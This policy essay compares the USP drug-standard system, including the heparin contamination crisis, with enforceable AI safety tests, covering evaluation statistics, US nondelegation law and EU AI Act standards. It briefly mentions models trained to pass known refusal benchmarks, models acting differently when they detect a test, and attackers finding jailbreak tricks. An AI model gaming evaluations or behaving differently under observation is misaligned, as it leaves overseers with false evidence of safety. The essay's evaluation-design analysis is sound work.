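The recalled heparin contained over-sulphated chondroitin sulphate (OSCS), which someone had made by chemically altering chondroitin, a cheaper substance found in dietary supplements. OSCS also slows clotting, so heparin diluted with it could pass the official assay. But it set off reactions in the blood that can make blood pressure collapse. OSCS does not occur in nature, and investigators concluded that the adulteration was deliberate. Szajek, Chess and colleagues think that the motive was profit but that the full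 story may never come out (*The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis*, 2016).

The number of deaths is uncertain. In June 2008, USP reported more than 200 deaths with a suspected link to the contaminant (*US Pharmacopeia announces revised heparin monographs and reference standards*, Medical Xpress, 2008). Devlin and colleagues give more than 100 in North America. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, and a later USP account also puts American deaths at over 80. Many of the patients were already very ill, so it was probably hard to tell which deaths the heparin had caused.

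Because the contaminated heparin had the right potency, chemists had to examine its molecular structure. Researchers at the FDA, the Ronzoni Institute in Milan and two American universities identified the contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), by June 2008. Laboratories used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged, and a technique that separates molecules by electrical charge. OSCS produced a distinct NMR signal.

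USP then revised the monograph in three stages. In 2008, within about three months, it added NMR and the charge-based test as checks on identity. In 2009 it replaced the clotting assay with a more specific one that measures heparin's action on two clotting enzymes, and tightened the limits on impurities. In 2014 it added limits on the size of the molecules, after 21 laboratories in eight countries measured 122 samples to find out what normal heparin looked like. A full NMR analysis needs a specialist, and manufacturers' technicians often had little experience, so USP's experts wrote a simpler version in which the technician looks for five groups of signals and checks that certain regions of the chart are empty.

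Szajek and colleagues, some of whom worked for USP or the FDA, do not think another contaminant could get past the new monograph's tests. Devlin and colleagues are less confident, because chemists developed the new screening methods mainly to find OSCS. The monograph is broader than a test for one substance, since its limits on molecular size and its rule about empty regions should catch some contaminants that nobody has thought of. But the people who wrote it are not the best judges of whether it is complete. USP's chief executive said in 2008 that monographs generally test for known impurities and "not for unknown contaminants", and USP's *General Notices and Requirements* contains a later proposal to state that a monograph cannot always include a test for every impurity.

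The contaminated heparin was unsafe but passed the official test because the assay measured an effect of heparin that another substance could also produce. Contamination also doesn't always cause harm. Doctors at a Brazilian hospital found that OSCS made up about 5% of their heparin by mass, but none of their patients had a reaction, apparently because that batch of the contaminant had lost its harmful activity.

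An AI benchmark can fail in much the same way without fraud. If a developer trains a model to refuse the kinds of request that appear in a well-known test, the model's score will improve even if it still helps someone who asks differently.

### The same fields for an AI model

The invented evaluation in the opening section measured how many machines a model could take over on a simulated network of fifty. The table turns it into something closer to a monograph. All the entries for the AI model are also invented.

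| Field | Acetaminophen | AI model | Agreed method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and tools | Identity test | Version 4.1, safeguards off, with a command line and ordinary hacking tools | In part |
| Hazard | Named impurities | Breaking into company networks without human help | In part |
| Task set | Assay procedure | 40 simulated networks, half of them never published | No |
| Effort to draw out ability | None needed | Two engineers for four weeks, then ten attempts at each network | No |
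| Scoring | Ratio of peaks | Machines from which the model retrieves a hidden file | In part |
| Acceptance limit | 98.0% to 102.0% | An average of no more than five machines | No |
| Uncertainty | 1% limit on variation between readings | The 95% upper bound must also be under five | Methods exist, but no common requirement |
| Retesting | Each batch | After any change to the model or its tools, and every three months | No |

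A more skilful evaluator can in effect make an AI model stronger, as no chemist can with acetaminophen, because the model's performance depends on the instructions it receives, the software around it and any extra training. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, cite evidence that each of these can change results considerably, and at the time they found no protocol for using or documenting them. The nearest problem in pharmacy is extraction, where a chemist who fails to dissolve all the morphine out of a piece of opium will report too little. But the chemist can repeat the extraction until no more morphine comes out, whereas an evaluator has no comparable sign that testing has revealed everything a model can do. An enforceable specification would therefore have to set a minimum effort for evaluators, and probably raise it as attackers' methods improved.

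The first field is also harder to fill in than it looks, because a developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools without changing its name, and nobody has agreed how much change makes it a new product. The specification must also say whether the safeguards are on. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which Meta tested to see whether it would comply with harmful requests. Anyone with a copy of the model could cheaply remove its safeguards by further training, so the result was poor evidence of what the model might do in the world.

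Scoring is easy when software can check the answer, as with the hidden file, but much harder when someone has to judge whether four paragraphs of chemistry would help a poisoner.

AI testing has no established counterpart to a reference sample, but an old, openly available model could serve as one. Every laboratory would first run the test on that same model, and a score well outside the expected range would show that something was wrong with the laboratory's set-up before it tested anything new. This would help other teams reproduce a result and run the test on their own equipment, two things Paskov and colleagues want from evaluations. It would not help much with a third, which is that results should hold outside the test.

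### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 requests for help with serious crimes, drawn at random from a large pool, and the model refuses them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

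The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, and a model that fails 1% of the time would produce that result in about one test in twenty. A bound of 0.01% requires about 30,000 clean trials. At that rate, a service handling ten million such requests a day would still fail about a thousand times a day. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

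The approximation is less accurate for small tests, which also can't rule out high success rates. If a model fails in all ten attempts to break into a network, the exact upper bound on its success rate is 26%. A model with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another ten attempts, and an attacker may need only one success.

A specification also needs a rule on retesting. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 clean trials. If its developer can run the test twenty times, with fresh requests each time, and report only the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 63%.

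All these figures hold only if the trials are independent, and AI test sets often contain many versions of the same question. A set of 300 requests might consist of 30 situations, each in ten wordings. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the evaluator effectively has 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. If the correlation between wordings is 0.5, a standard adjustment divides the 300 trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 55 trials and a bound of roughly 5.5%.

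In AI 800-3, a report on evaluation statistics, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) analysed 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. It used a method that separates the difficulty of the questions from other sources of variation, and so estimates how a model would do on similar questions outside the benchmark. This method handles related questions better than a simple average does, but it cannot fix a set of questions that leaves out the dangerous ones.

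Scoring errors also weaken the bound. If the scorer misses one failure in five, 300 trials with no detected failures support a bound of about 1.25% instead of 1%.

Attackers cause a more serious problem because they don't choose their requests at random. They look for whatever works, learn from each refusal and share what they find. A model might fail on one in 100,000 requests from the evaluator's pool but almost every time on a particular trick. Once that trick is public, the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger. Evaluators can hire people to search for such tricks, but if they find none, no formula like 3/n can bound the risk, because the value of the search depends on how good the searchers were.

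The bound applies only to the model version, tools and requests tested, so a new tool or a new kind of user can make the old trials irrelevant. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Processes, tests and limits

Most published AI standards specify a process for organisations to follow. ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management system. A company can follow both without running any particular test on its model. The same is true of NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), which include draft advice to developers on managing deliberate misuse of their models.

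NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came closer to testing with its January 2026 draft, AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The practices are voluntary, and CAISI acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose. The draft describes a testing process but leaves the evaluator to decide which benchmark to use and what score is good enough. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Reliability matters because two agents with the same average score may differ greatly in how consistently they reach it.

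The government AI institutes, including CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, also work together through an international network. The network's best-practice document, published by Singapore AISI (2026), does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret its results, adversarial testing of safeguards, or tests of agents. For agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including AI 800-2. These limits are sensible for one document, but the fifty-machine test would need almost everything the document leaves out.

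CAISI's newest draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), which NIST released for comment on 24 November, deals with uplift, the extra ability a person gains by using a model. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, a term NIST has begun to use in its titles.) For some hazards, uplift is better to measure than a model's exam score, because a model that knows a great deal of biology can still give a trained biologist no new help, while one that knows less can make a large difference to a beginner.

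A few projects supply tests or the means to run them. The UK institute's Inspect is software that lets different laboratories run and score the same evaluation. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, as Defense One (2026) describes it, gives developers common data that their models have not seen, with common measures and scoring. It is the closest in form to a USP assay of the government projects. But its first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and a good score on those is not evidence that a model is safe.

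MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has gone furthest towards a complete specification. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests a chatbot's answers to thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard and keeps some of the prompts secret. It grades most systems by comparison with reference models, but a system earns the top grade only if it gives unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The benchmark therefore specifies a property, a test and a limit. Thousands of prompts are enough to measure a rate that low if they are varied enough. However, the main test covers conversations, so a system with the top grade might still be able to break into a network if given the tools.

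None of these government or ISO/IEC documents sets a limit on a dangerous capability. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether it set any such limits.

### The companies' own limits

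The closest equivalent to acceptance limits for dangerous capabilities is in the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), an Oxford memo, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. A typical framework names a few catastrophic hazards, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes a level of capability for each. A model that reaches that level needs stronger safeguards or cannot go on sale.

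The frameworks are ahead of the general risk standards in several ways. Some companies use a quick first test to decide whether a model needs a deeper one. Google's framework provides for testing models with the kind of added software that users are likely to build, and OpenAI's provides for testing by outsiders. The general standards seldom cover these practices, partly because they were written with narrower AI systems in mind. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, and a frontier model is out of date long before then.

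But the companies usually describe their limits in words, as a scenario to avoid, and seldom explain why they drew the line where they did. OpenAI has two levels for each hazard, "high" and "critical", while Amazon has one. Even within one company, it is unclear whether the same level means the same amount of risk for a biological hazard as for a cyber one.

Ziosi and colleagues' most important criticism is that the frameworks seldom explain how to get from a test result to a risk. Under the standard for medical devices, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose a model takes over six machines in the simulated network, one more than the invented limit. That result does not give the probability that someone will use the model to shut down a hospital next year, or the number of patients who would suffer. A drug monograph doesn't explain this step either, but it can rely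 on years of evidence about what the drug does at its normal strength.

The memo contrasts this with aviation, where the limit on catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A numerical limit is more definite than a scenario and easier for a regulator to enforce. But by the 3/n rule, demonstrating it by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, which is impractical. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the failure rate from those of individual parts and the chance that a backup fails at the same time. AI developers cannot yet break a model down into parts with known failure rates, so they could not check whether it met such a limit.

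## How government can check or override a private standard

Models and attackers will both improve, so whoever writes an AI safety test will have to keep revising it. The 1906 Act let a private committee's revisions become law automatically, but Congress probably could not give an AI standards body the same power today. American courts let private bodies draft rules that bind the public, but usually only if a government agency can reject or change the draft.

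### The rule against private lawmaking

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Congress may leave the details to a federal agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and nearly every statute passes that test. Courts are stricter when Congress gives power to a private body, under the private nondelegation doctrine. The usual justification is accountability. In *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, pointed out that nobody elects or nominates the people who run a private body, and nobody in government can remove or impeach them.

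The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). It concerned a 1935 law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half its miners, set maximum hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules could be business rivals of those who had to obey them. The next year, Congress passed a new law under which private coal boards could only propose prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that arrangement in 1940.

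In 2008 Congress required the Federal Railroad Administration and Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write performance standards together. The standards also affected the freight companies whose tracks Amtrak uses, and an arbitrator could settle any disagreement between the agency and Amtrak. A federal appeals court in Washington struck the arrangement down in 2013 because the government had only an equal say. The Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2015 because it held that Amtrak was part of the government, so it did not decide how much power a private company could have had.

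In 2016 the appeals court also objected that Amtrak had a commercial interest in the rules it was helping to impose on other railways. Two years later the court removed the arbitrator from the law and upheld the rest, because Amtrak could no longer impose rules without the government's agreement. A small AI developer might raise the same objection to a standards body run by its largest competitors.

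*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telecommunications service for poor and rural customers. Telecommunications carriers pay a percentage of their revenue into the fund, which a private non-profit company runs. Each quarter the company projects the fund's expenses, adds up the carriers' revenue estimates and sends the figures to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which uses them to set the percentage. The Supreme Court noted that the percentage was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, argued that the scheme gave away Congress's power, partly to a private company.

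The Court disagreed by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the Court held that the FCC had kept all the decision-making authority and relied on the company only for non-binding advice. The FCC appointed the company's board and approved its budget, and the company made no policy. The FCC could also revise the figures before they took effect, although under its own rules they count as approved if it takes no action for 14 days.

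### The horse racing cases

In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety in thoroughbred racing. Five of the Authority's nine directors come from outside the industry, but the industry's fees pay for its work.

Under the original law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in November 2022. Congress amended it within weeks to let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. *Off to the Races* (2026), by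 the law firm FBT Gibbons, reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended law have accepted its rulemaking provisions.

They disagree about enforcement. The Authority, through a private contractor, can investigate people, search their premises and fine them. In one case its investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in a trailer. They fined him $5,000 and banned him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. The FTC can overturn a fine, but its rules do not automatically suspend a penalty during an appeal.

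In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that these enforcement powers were unconstitutional. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, compared the Authority to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers. Even if the mayor can cancel a ticket later, the club still enforces the law. The statute also gave the FTC no say in whether the Authority investigated or sued.

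The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result six months earlier. It relied on the two layers of review after a sanction and on the FTC's power to write rules restraining the Authority's investigators. It also stressed that the states had asked it to strike down the enforcement provisions in every use, so they had to show that no use could be lawful. The Fifth Circuit describes more realistically what happens to a person under investigation, but the Sixth Circuit's reasoning does not rule out a challenge by that person.

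The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the law remains in force in most of its territory. In May 2026, the states appealing from the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to take their case, according to the Court's docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority had completed its response by 28 August, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026).

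It now looks fairly safe legally for an AI standards body to write tests that a public agency can reject or rewrite. Searching a developer's offices or fining the developer would be much riskier, at least in the Fifth Circuit.

### Later editions of the Pharmacopoeia

No agency approves a new edition of the USP before it takes effect, so the drug clause looks like the kind of law the Fifth Circuit rejected in 2022. The Supreme Court has never struck the clause down. Lower courts and state courts have dealt with similar laws in several ways.

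The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a state law that used the USP to define drugs in *State v. Wakeen* (1953). It reasoned that the legislature had not delegated power to the USP's publisher, which wrote the book for doctors and pharmacists and would have revised it whether or not Wisconsin had a drug law. The Kansas Supreme Court was stricter in *State v. Crawford* (1919), when it struck down a law requiring electrical wiring to follow the National Electrical Code. Courts can also avoid deciding whether a legislature has delegated its power by reading a law as adopting only the edition that existed when the law was passed.

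Federal courts have been wary of letting the government use the USP to decide which products count as drugs. In 1975 the FDA argued that a home pregnancy test was a drug, partly because the USP listed its chemicals. A federal judge in New Jersey rejected the argument in *United States v. Article of Drug, Ova II*, warning that a literal reading of the statute would give a private body power to extend the law. Two years later another federal court refused to treat high-dose vitamins A and D as drugs merely because they appeared in the official books. Neither court questioned the use of the USP to measure the strength of an ordinary medicine.

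The Wisconsin court's reasoning would be hard to apply to a body set up to write legal tests for AI, because its tests would not have existed first as professional guidance. The drug clause is also easier to defend because the variation clause lets a manufacturer opt out of the official strength. A law that kept a dangerous model off the market until it passed a test would presumably offer no such choice.

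### The government's power over drug tests

In 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent, killed 107 people. The 1938 Act that followed required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)* notes that Congress also added identity to the properties for which the Pharmacopeia's standards were binding, and barred the Secretary of Agriculture, who was then responsible for the FDA, from changing the official tests on his own initiative.

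If the Secretary thought a test was missing or inadequate, he first had to tell the body that revised the USP. If that body failed "within a reasonable time" to supply a test he considered adequate, he had to write one by regulation. The same procedure applies today under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. European law gives the Commission a similar fallback for AI.

Suppose the USP's committee adopts the lenient assay from the powdered-root example, so that weak root passes. The government can tell the USP about the problem and eventually substitute a better assay. But if the committee lowers the required strength from 10% to 8%, this procedure doesn't help, because it covers only tests and methods of assay. The FDA would need another power to deal with the weaker standard, such as its control over the approval of new drugs.

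The override also depends on officials noticing that something is wrong. With heparin, the gap in the official assay became known only after patients fell ill. The USP then revised the entry, so the government did not need to issue its own test by regulation.

### Brokers, power lines and company accounts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. When FINRA drafts a rule, the SEC publishes it for comment and then has 45 days, extendable to 90, to approve it, reject it or begin a longer review. The longer review can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some changes, including many fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within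 60 days of filing.

The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, enforce them directly, remove FINRA's directors for cause, or withdraw FINRA's role altogether. Duncan contrasts these powers with the FTC's weaker position in horse racing, where the statute names one private body and gives the FTC no way to replace it. Some American proposals for AI copy the FINRA model, and whether the government could replace the chosen body would matter if that body did poor work.

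Even FINRA's position is less secure than it was. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, the appeals court in Washington barred it from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion. A later review would have been little help to a firm that could no longer do business. The same would probably be true of a small AI developer forced to withdraw its only model.

After a 2003 blackout cut power to about 50 million people, Congress made reliability standards for the high-voltage grid mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private non-profit, writes them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it cannot write the text itself. Congress told FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its views on how a standard would affect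 competition. NERC can fine a utility, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can also impose penalties on its own initiative.

In April 2013 gunmen damaged transformers at a substation in California. On 7 March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC filed one 77 days later, on 23 May. FERC approved it on 20 November, 181 days after the filing, but ordered NERC to remove the word "widespread", which FERC thought would let utilities leave out some important sites. The process took more than eight months even though NERC cooperated and the danger was obvious.

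The SEC supervises accounting standards much more lightly. It has legal authority to set the rules for public companies' accounts, but since 1973 it has relied on the private Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress set conditions for recognising such a body. The body must be private and have trustees who serve the public interest, most of whom have no recent association with an accounting firm. It must be able to act promptly by majority vote. The SEC does not approve each standard, but it can refuse to follow one. In 1978 it declined to require oil companies to use the only method the FASB had allowed for exploration costs.

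The 2002 law also changed how the FASB gets its money. Until then it had relied partly on contributions from accounting firms and companies, which could stop giving if they disliked its decisions. Public companies must now pay a fee based on their market value, which the SEC reviews each year. Leading AI developers could fund a standards body in the same way, so that none of them could threaten to withhold its contribution over a test it disliked. A fee would also reduce the pressure to sell the standards, which is a problem for the USP and many other standards bodies.

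Secure funding didn't protect the FASB from political pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of a House subcommittee demanded that it relax its rules on valuing assets at market prices and threatened to legislate. The board relaxed them about three weeks later. Congress had not changed the law or formally overruled the FASB, so a government can have influence beyond the formal powers in the table below.

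| Standard | Who proposes | Who approves | Who can amend | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug tests since 1938 | The USP | No public approval of each revision | The USP, or the government if an inadequate test goes uncorrected | The FDA, through the federal courts |
| Brokers' rules | FINRA | SEC | FINRA with the SEC's approval, or the SEC itself | FINRA, with SEC review, or the SEC itself |
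| Electric reliability | NERC | FERC | NERC with FERC's approval; FERC can order it to propose a change | NERC and its regional bodies, with FERC review, or FERC itself |
| Company accounts | FASB | No public approval of each standard; the SEC recognises the body | FASB, or the SEC for public companies' accounts | SEC |
| Horse racing since 2022 | Horseracing Authority | FTC | The Authority with the FTC's approval, or the FTC itself | The Authority and its contractor, with later FTC review of sanctions |

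Congress meant the SEC, the FTC and FERC to have some independence from the president. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* against laws protecting the heads of such agencies from dismissal. *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* (Somin, 2026) raises the possibility that some of these agencies are now unlawful because Congress created them to be independent.

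Presidential control of the agency may make a private standard easier to defend under the nondelegation cases, because an elected official is accountable for it. That control also gives a developer with allies in the White House another way to get a test weakened. If the agency can amend the standard, a strict private committee could not prevent the change.

### Who can read the rules

A standards body that sells its text has a reason to keep it off the internet. But people bound by a rule should be able to read it, as should anyone who wants to check whether the test is any good. When an American agency incorporates a private standard into a rule, the text must be "reasonably available" to the people affected, but not necessarily free. Anyone can inspect a copy at the Office of the Federal Register in Washington, though this is little help to a small company in Oregon.

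Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit run by Carl Malamud, bought standards that federal or state law had incorporated and posted them online. ASTM, which writes technical standards for many industries, and two other standards bodies, including the publisher of the National Electrical Code, sued for copyright infringement. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the non-commercial posting of incorporated standards was fair use. Although the standards had been online for years, the plaintiffs had produced little firm evidence of lost sales.

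The court stopped short of declaring that nobody can own the law. The bodies kept their copyrights and did not have to publish anything, so a volunteer still had to buy each standard and risk a lawsuit. The decision concerned the text of the standards and did not give anyone a right to the equipment, software or reference samples that a test might require.

The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the problem through the public's right to see official documents. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four standards, most of them on toy safety, that private European bodies had written at the Commission's request. The Commission refused, citing those bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024, the Court of Justice overruled both (case C-588/21 P). It held that such standards are part of EU law, because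 products that meet them are legally presumed to comply, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the reasons for secrecy.

That decision dealt with requests to the Commission and did not settle who would pay for general access. In the cigarette case of April 2026, the same court went further and required free access to standards of this kind, if necessary at the EU's expense. This resolves part of the standards bodies' financial objection, but only if public money replaces their sales income.

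A developer that can read every question in an AI test can train its model to pass, a problem that tests of toys and electrical wiring don't have. A regulator can publish the hazard, the scoring method and the acceptance limit in full, but it may have to keep some of the tasks secret while they are in use.

### A test that changes every three months

Suppose Congress gives legal force to the hypothetical fifty-machine hacking test, which allows ten attempts at each machine and sets a limit of five takeovers on average. A private committee publishes a new edition every 91 days because attackers keep finding new methods.

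If each edition takes effect automatically, as under the 1906 Act, the law always contains the committee's latest work. If a public agency must first approve the edition, an older one stays in force until it does. The table applies several of the timetables already described, assuming that the agency uses all the time allowed and that this time starts when the committee publishes.

| Timetable | Age of an edition when it takes effect | Age when the next one replaces it |
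|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | 0 days | 91 days |
| FCC's quarterly figures | 14 days | 105 days |
| SEC's first deadline | 45 days | 136 days |
| FTC's deadline for racing rules | 60 days | 151 days |
| FERC's approval of the substation standard | 181 days | 272 days |
| SEC's longest review | 240 days | 331 days |

Under the FTC's timetable, each edition would take effect two months late but still be in force for a full quarter. Under the SEC's longest review, the committee would have published two newer editions before the first became law.

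Even the 60-day limit leaves room for delay. In racing, the period starts when the FTC publishes a proposal, and the Sixth Circuit noted that the law sets no deadline for publishing it. The court saw this as a useful safeguard, because the FTC could hold back a bad rule while it prepared a better one. For a test that goes out of date quickly, the lack of a deadline would also let an agency delay an inconvenient edition without ever rejecting it.

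The 14-day timetable is attractive, but the FCC's private administrator deals mostly with figures, and a change that looks just as technical can make an AI test much stricter. Suppose a test allows a model to take over at most five of fifty machines, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. With ten attempts per machine, the model has about a 9.6% chance of taking over a given machine, so on average it takes over 4.8 machines and passes. If the next edition allows a hundred attempts per machine, the chance rises to about 63% and the average to nearly 32 machines, so the same model fails by a wide margin under the same limit.

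The number of attempts is therefore a policy choice, and an agency should have enough time to consider it. Replacing one set of simulated networks with another of the same difficulty is closer to maintenance. A law could require the agency to set the hazard, the acceptance limit and the number of attempts through its ordinary procedure, but let the committee replace the networks each quarter after a 14-day check.

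Someone would have to show that the difficulty was the same. The committee could test the same older, openly available model on both the old and new networks. If the average number of machines it took over changed by more than a margin set in advance, the new edition would go to full review. This would catch an accidental change in difficulty for models like the reference model, but the same networks might be much easier or harder for a newer model. The agency would therefore also need engineers who could run the test. Without them, it might never object to anything, and under a rule that treats silence as approval, the committee would in practice be making the law.

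The committee needs a faster route for emergencies, because 60 days is a long time to wait if researchers find a method of attack that the current test misses completely. The committee could put a new task into effect at once, as FINRA can with some of its rules. The agency could suspend the task, and it would lapse after 90 days unless the agency approved it. The committee should not be able to relax a test this way, since a developer about to release a model would have an obvious reason to ask for it. Even an emergency tightening would be open to legal challenge if it bound developers before any official had seen it. Requiring an official to sign the order within a day or two would reduce that risk with little delay.

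Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens to models already on sale. An unchanged model could pass in January and fail in April, much as a druggist's stock could become illegal when a new edition of the USP took effect. Requiring an immediate retest makes sense if the new edition of the test covers an attack criminals are already using. If it only adds variety to the tasks, the developer could wait until the next scheduled test. A grace period would help firms plan, but it would add to the delays in the table for every model already in use.

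Frequent revision does make it easier to limit secrecy. When the committee retires a set of networks, it can publish them along with the results of the models tested on them. A developer that failed in January could examine the tasks in April, and an outside laboratory could check whether the tasks had measured anything useful. The committee could not reuse the published tasks, so it would need a steady supply of new ones and money to write them.

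## How the European Union uses private standards for AI

Under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, two private bodies write technical standards for certain uses of AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which of these standards take legal effect. For frontier models, the EU has so far relied on a voluntary code of practice.

### From request to presumption

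Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements", such as that a toy must be safe, and have left the technical details to standards bodies. In February 2026, the European Commission explained how this works for AI in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission starts by sending a formal request to one or more of three recognised standards bodies. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. Its first request, in May 2023, covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It issued an amended version in 2025, after the Act became law.

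CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its working groups write the drafts. When a draft is ready, people in any member country can comment on it in a public enquiry, even if they don't belong to their national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies then vote.

Next, the Commission assesses the standard. It often pays outside consultants to do this, but for AI its own staff are doing it with the consultants' checklist. They check that the text leaves no room for arbitrary choices, that others can reproduce the tests, and that the requirements concern the product and not the company's competence or resources. A standard that met all three criteria would look much like a USP monograph.

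If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that meets the standard gains a presumption of conformity, but only for the legal requirements that the standard covers. The citation refers to a dated edition, so JTC 21 can't change the legal effect by revising the standard. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

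Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. If the company follows a cited standard on quality management, a regulator must start by presuming that its quality management complies with the Act. The presumption does not cover the software's accuracy. The company could also ignore the standard and show compliance another way. Departing from a harmonised standard is not in itself an offence, whereas departing from the USP without disclosing it was an offence under the 1906 Act.

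### The Commission's fallback

The Commission can also write "common specifications" itself. As passed in 2024, Article 41 of the Act allows this if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, and if no suitable one is likely to appear within a reasonable time. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

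The American government has had a similar power over drug tests since 1938. The European Commission has not yet used its power to issue common specifications for AI, although the conditions for doing so seemed to exist. The standards were late, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that the delay worried it. But it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

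Its reluctance may be partly due to limited staff. About a dozen officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, and writing the standards from scratch would be a much bigger job. A specification that officials wrote in a hurry could also easily get less outside scrutiny than JTC 21's drafts do. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends using common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, with clearer safeguards to keep the drafting open and inclusive.

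The EU may soon replace its general law on standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal, which covers common specifications and adds requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. The Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the proposal.

### One cited standard

According to *European standardization in flux*, a study by Hennessy and Mügge in a Delft University of Technology journal, JTC 21 had 40 standards published or in progress in November 2025 and intended 31 of them as harmonised standards. A year later, one of them had completed the process.

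That standard is EN 18286, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the standard came out in July. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, says that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October.

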